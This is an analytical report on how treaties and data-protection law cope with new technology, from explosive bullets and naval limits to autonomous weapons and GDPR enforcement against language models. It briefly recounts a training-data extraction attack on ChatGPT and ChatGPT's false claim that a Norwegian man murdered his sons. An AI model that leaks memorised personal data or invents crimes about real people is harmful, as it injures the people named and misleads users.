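In 1863 the Russian military developed a bullet to blow up ammunition stores. It exploded on hitting a hard surface, but an 1867 version also exploded in soft targets, including people. Russia then invited other powers to St Petersburg, where in 1868 they renounced the use against one another of any projectile under 400 grams that was explosive or contained inflammable substances. According to the preamble, as printed in the ICRC's *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, a military commission fixed "the technical limits at which the necessities of war ought to yield" to humanity. The 400-gram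 limit fell in a wide gap between rifle bullets, which weighed a few dozen grams, and the lightest artillery shells, so armies could give up the exploding bullet and keep their artillery.

Gunmakers made explosive shells almost as small as the declaration allowed. The Hotchkiss revolving cannon of the 1870s, for example, fired a 37 mm shell of roughly 450 grams. Aircraft later made lighter projectiles useful, and in the First World War pilots fired explosive and incendiary bullets at airships and observation balloons. Jurists who drafted rules for air warfare in 1923 proposed allowing such ammunition to be used by or against aircraft, even by states bound by the declaration, but governments never adopted the draft.

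Armies now routinely use tracer rounds, exploding bullets for destroying equipment and small grenades, all under 400 grams. Scharre and Lamberth observe that this breaks the letter of the declaration but keeps to its spirit, because armies have not commonly used bullets meant to explode inside the body. The rule still covers the Russian bullet, but it has become badly over-inclusive. How much difference it has made is uncertain, since ordinary bullets already disable soldiers. The parties have never updated the declaration or its weight limit, although the final clause in the ICRC text lets them make a new agreement whenever someone puts forward a definite proposal. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law describes the surviving rule by its purpose rather than by weight, as a ban on the anti-personnel use of bullets that explode within the human body.

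### The 10,000-ton cruiser

In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to avoid an expensive race in warships. It limited the total tonnage of their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. It also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not the number of cruisers a navy could build. The negotiators set the tonnage limit just above the biggest cruisers of the day because Britain did not want to scrap its recently built cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons, and the American navy wanted large ships that could cross the Pacific.

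All five navies were soon building cruisers up to the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, bigger than most of those they replaced. The treaty's definition of an aircraft carrier began at 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the carrier *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to keep it from counting against the national quota. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the definition to smaller carriers and limited the number of cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches. Japan responded by building the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns per ship, then replaced them with 8-inch guns after the treaties had lapsed.

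Italy and Japan cheated, building several cruisers that exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by a tenth or more. The treaties provided for no inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could hardly miss it. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty's view in 1932 that a "large excess would be readily detected". Small excesses were not readily detected, so the precise limit had a wide margin in practice.

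Japan had long resented its ratio. It gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. The powers had complied well with the limits on battleships but less strictly with those on cruisers. The treaties reduced spending on large warships for more than a decade, but the powers kept arming in ways the treaties did not cover. Maintaining the limits also took a lot of negotiation, with further naval conferences in 1927, 1930 and 1935. The last produced a treaty without Japan that allowed limits to rise if Japan stayed out.

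### Missiles that fly 500 to 5,500 kilometres

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Such missiles could reach their targets with very little warning. The upper limit came from earlier talks on intercontinental missiles, in which the two sides had used 5,500 kilometres as roughly the shortest distance between their mainlands. The lower limit let both sides keep battlefield missiles such as the Scud. The two governments were worried about nuclear warheads, but they used range as a proxy and banned conventional missiles too because, as Scharre and Lamberth explain, a limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify.

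Satellites could not track these missiles, which were small and moved on trucks. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories either. In the second round, negotiators settled on much narrower access. The American plan covered a single missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Coe and Vaynman regard this change as critical to the deal. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

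The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but the United States and the Soviet Union both kept missiles of similar range on ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not cover. In 2012 Russia flew the RS-26 missile slightly more than 5,500 kilometres, which qualified it as intercontinental, and then tested it over much shorter distances. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia later gave that missile's range as 480 kilometres, just below the lower limit. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the American case rested on intelligence.

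The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019 and tested a ground-launched missile beyond 500 kilometres the same month. American and Russian officials had also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which was building such missiles. The range limits still covered the missiles that mattered, but the treaty did not cover all the states that owned them. Compliance was good while inspectors were present and broke down later. The treaty had a large effect and required 13 years of inspections.

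### Landmines and cluster munitions

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty covers any mine designed to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person, with no numerical threshold. Mines designed for vehicles remain legal, even if they have devices that kill anyone who tampers with them. By 2022, 164 states had joined, though the United States, Russia and China had not, and the parties had disposed of more than 53 million mines.

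Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the Ottawa Treaty. Poland's withdrawal, the last, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five states border Russia and cited their worsening security. The case study of Finland in the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) publication *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?") attributes the country's decision above all to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this.

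Their departure is good evidence that the definition still worked. If engineers had invented a legal substitute, Finland could have bought it and remained a party. Overton (2026) reports with alarm, in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, that Finland instead plans to acquire a million landmines. Mines that switch themselves off after a set time already existed in 1997, and the negotiators chose to ban them too, so they are not a later development that made the total ban over-inclusive.

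The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small explosive charges, many of which fail to explode at first and injure civilians later. It uses numbers to define an exception, which exempts weapons that hold fewer than ten charges, each heavier than four kilograms, if each charge can find a single target, destroy itself and deactivate itself. These features are proxies for a low risk to civilians, but they also suited weapons that some states already owned. Australia, for example, made sure the text exempted an artillery shell carrying two anti-tank charges.

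In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave this convention, for the same reason it gave for leaving the mine treaty. The convention still had 124 member countries in September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026).

Both treaties still cover the weapons they were written to ban and have needed little redrafting. Compliance among members was strong for years, and Scharre and Lamberth found that no signatory had used cluster munitions as of 2022. The treaties' effect on civilians depends heavily on states outside them. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The European withdrawals cannot explain that figure, because none took effect before the last days of the year.

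### Three ways to fail

A limit can fail because technology changes, because the parties stop wanting it, or because compliance is poorly checked. Only the 400-gram rule clearly failed because technology changed. Japan abandoned the naval limits, and the five European states left the mine ban, because they no longer thought the bargain served their security. Weak checking let navies build overweight cruisers and let the Soviet Union run a vast secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty banning one. These causes can also combine, as when Russia's complaints about China gave it a reason to break the INF Treaty and the end of inspections made breaking it easier.

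These causes of collapse need different remedies. New wording or a new number can repair a rule that technology has overtaken, as the London treaty did for small aircraft carriers. Redrafting would not have kept Finland in the mine ban, and it does not help when nobody can detect a breach. Drafting rules to last therefore addresses technological change, which was the least common cause of collapse in these cases.

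Numerical limits had another weakness, which appeared well before any of them became obsolete. Designers built weapons right up to the limit or just outside it, as with the Hotchkiss shell, the *Ryūjō* and the RS-26. A company facing a numerical threshold in a statute has the same incentive. It cannot give notice and withdraw, as Japan and Finland did from their treaties, but it can lobby the legislature to change the law.

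## Weapons law that names a purpose instead of a device

A declaration adopted at the Hague conference of 1899 banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of steel cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine into the Allied trenches. Germany could argue that it had kept to the declaration, because a cylinder is not a projectile. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", however an army delivered them. It prohibited only their use in war, so states could still make and store them.

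### The general purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned making and keeping the weapons. Such a ban was harder to draft because many of the ingredients have peaceful uses. Both treaties ban every substance in a broad class unless the holder has a permitted purpose for it, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion.

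The biological treaty covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", if their types and quantities have no peaceful or protective justification. The chemical treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

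A waterworks can therefore hold tonnes of chlorine to disinfect water, but an army that loads the same chlorine into bombs has a chemical weapon. A laboratory may keep a few grams of the nerve agent sarin to test gas masks, but several tonnes would be illegal whatever its director said they were for. Unlike the laser protocol, the quantity test gives inspectors some physical evidence of intent.

The biological convention's wording has continued to work well as science has advanced. In 1973, a year after states began signing the convention, researchers in California spliced genes from one organism into another and founded genetic engineering. The ban already covered engineered germs, and the parties have confirmed this at their review conferences without amending the text.

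### Lists for the inspectors

Factory managers need to know which chemicals to report, and inspectors need to know which plants to visit. The criterion is too general to settle either question, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also has three lists of named chemicals and chemical families, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and which industry now uses in huge quantities to make plastics.

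Plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must declare it, and the larger ones must admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. The threshold for declaring a Schedule 3 chemical is 30 tonnes a year.

The convention thus combines a technology-neutral ban with technology-specific duties to report and to accept inspection. If a list becomes outdated, inspectors may miss a new weapon, but the weapon is still illegal. States can also update the lists by a simpler procedure than the one for amending the treaty.

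### Novichok

Soviet chemists secretly developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the programme, revealed its existence in 1992, the year diplomats completed the convention's text, but the convention's lists included none of the agents. The criterion still covered them from 29 April 1997, when the convention took effect. Mirzayanov published chemical structures in 2008, but the OPCW's scientific advisers reported a few years later that they knew too little to say whether the agents existed. Governments that knew more had a reason to keep quiet, because a public listing would also tell others what to make.

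On 4 March 2018, according to British prosecutors, Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, at his home in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that held the poison. Britain could accuse Russia of breaking the convention without waiting for the agent to be added to its lists. Russia denied making or using the agent, but didn't claim that an unlisted nerve agent was legal.

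Canada, the Netherlands and the United States then proposed adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and Russia proposed additions of its own. On 27 November 2019 the parties adopted entries from both proposals. This was their first change to the lists, and it took effect on 7 June 2020. That August the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found that his samples contained a nerve agent closely related to the new entries. A small change to the molecule had again put it outside the schedules, but the ban still covered it.

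Earlier listing would have made it easier to question laboratories and suppliers that handled the ingredients. It might not have prevented either poisoning, since a government willing to murder with a nerve agent would be unlikely to declare its stock.

### Where the purpose test comes under strain

Chlorine is on none of the schedules because industry uses it widely. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on rebel-held towns. In Douma, on 7 April 2018, the gas killed 43 people. Syria and Russia disputed the facts, but neither argued that the ban left out chlorine. Because a tank of chlorine, unlike a tank of sarin, is not strong evidence of a violation in itself, investigators had to work out how it had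 been used from witnesses, craters and damaged cylinders.

The convention lets police use riot-control agents such as tear gas but forbids them "as a method of warfare", partly because soldiers who can't identify a gas may assume it is lethal and retaliate with something deadlier. Governments disagree about what counts as warfare. A US executive order of 1975, still in force, lets American troops use tear gas in some defensive situations, such as rescuing downed aircrew. Soldiers in Ukraine have reported thousands of attacks with irritant gas, and OPCW laboratories found the tear gas CS in samples from the front in 2024 and 2025.

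Drugs that knock people out exposed a larger gap in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement but does not define law enforcement. In October 2002 Chechen militants held more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre, and Russian forces pumped in an aerosol containing relatives of the painkiller fentanyl. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. Russia could call the operation law enforcement. The parties to the convention took until December 2021 to decide, by 85 votes to 10, that law enforcement does not justify spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system. They had to clarify the exception but did not need to change the definition of toxic chemicals.

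### Similar bans, different records

Both conventions still cover the harms that led states to write them, and they permit the peaceful uses that a flat ban on toxic chemicals would have stopped. Their compliance records differ much more. The biological convention has no inspectors and no lists to guide inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its germ-weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Talks on adding inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

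The chemical convention has 193 parties, and a large majority appear to have complied, though Syria cheated under inspection and Russia has been accused of keeping a secret programme. This record is better than the biological convention's, which suggests that inspections help. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Soviet Union violated the biological convention during the Cold War and the chemical convention took effect only after the Cold War had ended.

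The strongest evidence that the convention had an effect is that the eight countries that declared chemical stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes in all, had destroyed them by July 2023. Some of this would have happened anyway, because Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on large cuts in 1990. But the convention extended the destruction to other countries and let inspectors watch it.

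The Chemical Weapons Convention has been expensive to maintain, though little of the money is spent on redrafting it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements it, employs roughly 500 people and costs its members more than €70 million a year. The Biological Weapons Convention costs very little to run, and nobody checks whether its parties obey it.

### Rules that cover every weapon

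Some laws of war apply to weapons of every kind. The ban on unnecessary suffering, now in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury". Lawyers weigh the injury against the military advantage, often by asking whether another available weapon would do the same job with less suffering. The rule sets no scale for that comparison. In 1997 the ICRC proposed medical measures, one of which would have made any weapon suspect if it killed more than a quarter of its victims on the battlefield. Governments objected that such measures did not account for military advantage, and the ICRC withdrew them in 2001.

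The International Court of Justice faced the same difficulty in 1996, when it answered a question from the UN General Assembly about whether nuclear weapons were legal. The judges agreed that the laws of war cover weapons invented after states wrote those laws. Nuclear weapons were therefore clearly covered, but that did not settle what the laws required. The court advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but could not decide whether this held for a state defending its survival. The judges split seven to seven on that passage, and the court's president broke the tie.

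The Martens clause is broader still. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed it at The Hague in 1899 to end a dispute about civilians who resist an occupying army. Under its modern form, custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" protect people in cases that no treaty covers. Campaigners argue that public revulsion can therefore make a weapon illegal. Many governments reply that the clause only confirms that other law still applies. No international court has outlawed a weapon based on the clause alone.

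Article 36 of Additional Protocol I turns these principles into a procedure. A state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty is not tied to any particular technology and applies before the weapon is used. About 175 states are parties, but published counts have usually found evidence of regular reviews in fewer than 20 states. The United States is not a party but has reviewed its weapons since 1974.

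A review binds a government only to its own opinion, and few governments publish the results. In 1988, American lawyers conducting such a review decided that blinding lasers caused no unnecessary suffering. The Pentagon gave up the weapon seven years later because of a policy decision and a treaty campaign. These general rules apply to any weapon and need almost no redrafting, but it is hard to find a weapon that they removed without help from a more specific treaty.

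### Defining autonomous weapons by function

For more than a decade, members of the CCW, the parent treaty of the laser protocol, have debated whether the general rules are enough for autonomous weapons. The talks began with informal meetings in 2014, and states created a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

The proposed definitions of autonomous weapons describe what a weapon does, not how it works. According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, the most common one comes from a 2012 Pentagon directive and covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further human intervention. The version the expert group adopted on 4 September 2026 covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes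 death, without intervention by a human operator. It doesn't mention artificial intelligence, so a naval gun from the 1980s that fires automatically could meet the definition as easily as a drone guided by a neural network.

According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, said this definition was meant to "withstand the test of time". The American delegate praised the definition as flexible without being too broad or too narrow.

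Its reach is still uncertain. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, examines the words "operating together", which replaced a requirement that the parts be functionally integrated. Under the old wording, a weather station that sent data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery could fire without it. Under the new wording, a sensor in a military network might count as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack. States might then have to review the sensor under Article 36, and Sari doubts that they clearly intended this.

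The definition may also miss software that recommends targets to a person. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that an earlier draft would not cover such decision-support systems, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The adopted wording probably leaves the same gap, since a human still intervenes. An army could keep such a system outside the definition by having an operator approve each target, even if the operator had only seconds to decide.

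### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the September meeting that the laws of war already apply fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It expects autonomy to reduce harm to civilians and wants each state to choose its own form of human control. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) takes a similar legal view, arguing that the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians limits when and where armies may use autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

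Supporters of a treaty object that the general rules leave too much open. As In den Bosch told ThePrint, some see a gap in accountability because the laws of war impose duties on states and individuals, not on machines. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC focuses on what the machines would have to judge. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of hitting the wounded or those trying to surrender. A machine might also strike a civilian bus that had carried troops but had since returned to civilian use and regained its protection, whereas a tank is always a military target.

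The ICRC therefore wants two additions, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. The ban would cover weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", the phrase the Mine Ban Treaty uses to define an anti-personnel mine. It would apply whatever technique a weapon uses, but it would decide in advance whether such weapons may be used against people, which existing law leaves to commanders.

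Without additions of this kind, a new text may change little. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, a draft from December 2025, prohibited autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that nobody could use lawfully, but existing law already forbids armies to use such weapons. The draft also repeated the Martens clause almost word for word and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a standard whose content would depend on the circumstances. Only one duty in the draft named a technique. It required preventing a weapon from significantly changing its own mission through "real-time machine learning" without human intervention.

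France listed limits on such changes among the elements missing from the September text. France and the United States also said that states had not yet agreed how to review modified weapons. That matters for Article 36 because an update can change how a weapon chooses targets after lawyers have approved it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down". The broad definition was easier to accept because few new obligations depended on it. In 1995, by contrast, governments refused a technology-neutral ban on blinding because it would have bound them.

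### The decision of 21 November 2026

Support for a treaty had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states ready to negotiate from the group's text rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots during the November review conference, gives a higher count. Jurist describes some of those 98 as supporting a binding instrument and others as only being open to negotiating one. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus. In Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the philanthropic group Lex International names the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations.

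The conference opened with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. As Løvold reports, supporters first accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts, and then a text that left its legal force undecided. By half past three on the last morning, Russia's objections had also removed the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".

The parties instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The previous mandate had asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), so the group now has to draft a complete text. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

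Nobody can judge compliance or effect yet because no instrument exists. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, in addition to many informal consultations, and the United States has asked for more sessions each year. Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding protocol when the drafting ends.

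## Data protection: general principles applied to new machines

Data protection law works much like the purpose-based weapons treaties, but it binds companies and public bodies, and regulators can fine those that break it. Its main principles are older than the web, and courts and regulators have since applied them to search engines and, from 2023, to language models.

### From the OECD guidelines to the GDPR

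Some of the first data protection laws applied specifically to computers. Sweden's Data Act of 1973 required anyone who kept a register of people on a computer to obtain a permit. This was manageable while computers were rare, but as they spread, Sweden limited the permit requirement to sensitive registers in 1982.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, took a more general approach in its privacy guidelines of 1980. Its experts considered covering only automatic processing but found it hard to separate from manual processing, so they wrote eight non-binding principles that apply to both. In 1995 the EU turned similar principles into legal duties through its Data Protection Directive, which each member state had to write into national law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and applies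 directly in every member state. Recital 15, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the GDPR, states that protection "should be technologically neutral and should not depend on the techniques used", so that people cannot get round the law by changing technique.

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A car's number plate counts if whoever holds the number can realistically find the owner. Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

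Suppose a gym records its members' addresses to bill them. Purpose limitation bars the gym from later using the addresses for an incompatible purpose, such as selling them to a health insurer. The gym also needs at least one of six lawful bases, which include the member's consent, a contract, and the gym's own "legitimate interests" if the member's interests don't outweigh them. Under the accuracy principle, the gym must take every reasonable step to correct or delete wrong data, and members can demand a correction. A former member can also have data erased once the gym no longer needs it, with exceptions such as legal claims and free expression.

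### Search engines

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices about the auction of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, who had social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. Spain's data protection regulator let the newspaper keep the notices online, because the law had required it to print them, but ordered Google to stop linking to them.

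Google, founded three years after the directive was adopted, argued that it was not a controller because its software indexed web pages without distinguishing personal data from other content. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice largely agreed and warned against reading the directive literally. In May 2014 the Court ruled against Google. It held that a search engine decides the purposes and means of its own processing, and must on request remove links from the results for a person's name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or out of date. Strong public interest in the information can justify keeping a link.

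The *Google Spain* ruling brought search engines under European data protection law, which forbids most handling of data about health, religion or politics without explicit consent. Search engines handle such data about millions of people who never gave that consent. To let search engines keep operating, the Court held in 2019 that the ban applies to them only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means after somebody asks them to remove a link. Google has since received well over a million requests and removed about half of the links it assessed.

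### Italy and ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and ten days later Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, used existing law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after publishing more information about its training data, adding an age check and giving Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data.

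The investigation went on, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes it as the first GDPR fine for generative AI. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a lawful basis, told people too little about it, failed to report the March fault and had not checked users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

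A court in Rome annulled the whole decision against OpenAI by the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, on 18 March 2026 without considering whether the company had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads on its cross-border processing. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. OpenAI later incorporated an Irish subsidiary, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised as its main establishment in February 2024. Other regulators then sent their files to Dublin, but the Garante kept its own, arguing that the one-stop shop did not cover violations that were already over. The court held that the Garante had lost its authority nine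 months before it decided the case.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the enforcement record as "one fine, zero survivors". This count leaves out the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika. But the central question, whether a company may train a language model on personal data scraped from the web, remained undecided in the case that first raised it.

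### Does a trained model contain personal data?

A chatbot's answer about a real person is personal data, and so is a web page about that person in the training set. Regulators disagree about whether the model itself contains personal data. If it does, even storing or sharing the model falls under the GDPR, and people can demand that its developer correct or erase their data in the model.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a large language model contains no personal data. A model breaks text into short chunks called tokens, so that the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then sets billions of parameters that make "ller" likely to follow "Mü" in some contexts and unlikely in others. The name itself isn't stored, and a fragment such as "ller" doesn't identify anyone, unlike the vehicle identification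 numbers and internet addresses that the Court of Justice has treated as personal data. Researchers have extracted training text from models, but the Commissioner regards such attacks as difficult, expensive and possibly illegal, and the legal test covers only means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use. Denmark's regulator agrees that a model contains no personal data, and compares it to a statistical report.

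Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national regulators sit, whether AI models trained on personal data are anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the claim that they always are. The Board considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even in a form that only software can read. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, is insignificant for every person in the training data. Regulators must assess each model separately, using evidence the developer supplies.

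The Board has the stronger technical argument. A compressed photograph doesn't contain a face in readable form either, but anyone who opens the file can see the face. The Commissioner replies that a model, unlike an encrypted file, has no key that can restore its entire training set. But someone who wants one person's telephone number doesn't need the rest of the set. Extraction can also take little effort. In a paper the Board cites, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report recovering more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT for about $200, largely by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

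*Language models with and without personal data*, from the law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying a person, so the same model might hold personal data in one application and not in another, depending on which prompts people are likely to use. This approach fits the GDPR's wording well, but under it a developer who publishes a model can't know the model's legal status in advance.

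The dispute matters most to companies that use models they did not train. Under the Hamburg view, illegal training does not make it illegal to use the finished model. The Board holds that a company deploying a model that retains personal data should first make an appropriate check that the developer did not obtain the data unlawfully. The law firm Simmons & Simmons thinks this would take considerable effort (*Do LLMs actually store data?*). If the model is anonymous, the Board agrees that unlawful training should not affect its later use. This gives developers a reason to prevent memorisation, but also a reason to claim anonymity they can't prove.

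### Why one person is hard to remove

An organisation can delete a customer from a database by finding the entry. A model has no entries. Training adjusts its parameters in many small steps, and in the simplest version each step is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η × g(w(t), x(t))

Here w(t) is the list of parameters at step t, and x(t) is the batch of text used at that step. The function g gives the direction that would most increase the model's error on that text, so subtracting it reduces the error. The factor η sets the size of the change.

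If a page about one woman is in the training batch at step 500, it changes the model's parameters at step 501. Each later adjustment depends on the parameters at that point, so the page slightly changes those adjustments too. Subtracting the step 500 adjustment from the finished model would therefore not produce the model that would have existed without the page.

The exact remedy is to retrain the model without the page, which for a frontier model would cost many millions of dollars per request. Engineers can lower the cost by dividing the data among several smaller models and retraining only the one trained on the page, but the combined result is usually less accurate. Cheaper "unlearning" methods train the finished model a little further until it stops producing the information, but researchers have often recovered the information by rewording the question or training the model again.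 ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that the right to object becomes "largely theoretical" once a model has learned from the data.

### Correcting a false statement

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. The chatbot replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. This was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on his behalf.

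The GDPR clearly covers the complaint, because a false statement about an identifiable man is personal data. Even the Hamburg Commissioner accepts that people can demand correction of a chatbot's output. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes does not obviously amount to taking every reasonable step. The GDPR is much less clear about what OpenAI must do to comply, because the company could respond in several ways.

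OpenAI could block his name, but this would stop both the falsehood and any true answer about him or anyone else with the same name. In an earlier case, according to noyb, OpenAI told a man who wanted his date of birth corrected that it could not filter the date without blocking everything about him.

OpenAI could instead have the chatbot search the web before answering questions about people. It would then probably give an accurate reply or report that it had found nothing. But its parameters would be unchanged, so the same story might return whenever the search was switched off. Editing the parameters directly would be more thorough, though engineers can't guarantee that an edit will work for every wording of the question or leave other facts intact.

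Retraining might not help, because the training data probably contained no page describing Holmen as a murderer. The model more likely combined a few details about him with the pattern of many crime reports. There may therefore be no false record to erase, and removing the true pages about him could lead the model to produce more false claims. The Board's opinion anticipates part of this problem by treating inaccurate information that a model infers about someone as personal data too.

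In the Hamburg Commissioner's view, the right to correction applies only to a system's inputs and outputs, so a block or a reliable search would be enough. On the Board's view, Holmen might also have a claim against the model itself if people could still extract the story by reasonable means. In 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that correcting such errors was technically impossible for the time being, and offered erasure. The most workable answer resembles *Google Spain*, where the newspaper's page stayed online but Google removed links to it from its search results. A filter on a chatbot's output works similarly but protects people less when anyone can download the model and run it without the filter.

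### The cookie rule

Europe also has a narrower privacy rule in the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. Anyone who stores information on a user's device, or reads information already there, must have the user's consent unless the storage or access is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. The directive originally required companies only to inform users and let them refuse, but a 2009 amendment required consent. People call this the cookie rule, after the small files websites use to recognise returning visitors.

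The rule is technology-specific because a technical act triggers it, even though its operative text does not name cookies. It was abstract enough to cover later ways of tracking people through identifiers on their phones. But the act is a poor proxy for surveillance. The rule requires consent for a cookie that only counts a website's visitors, but not for tracking customers through account records on a company's own servers, although the GDPR still applies to that tracking.

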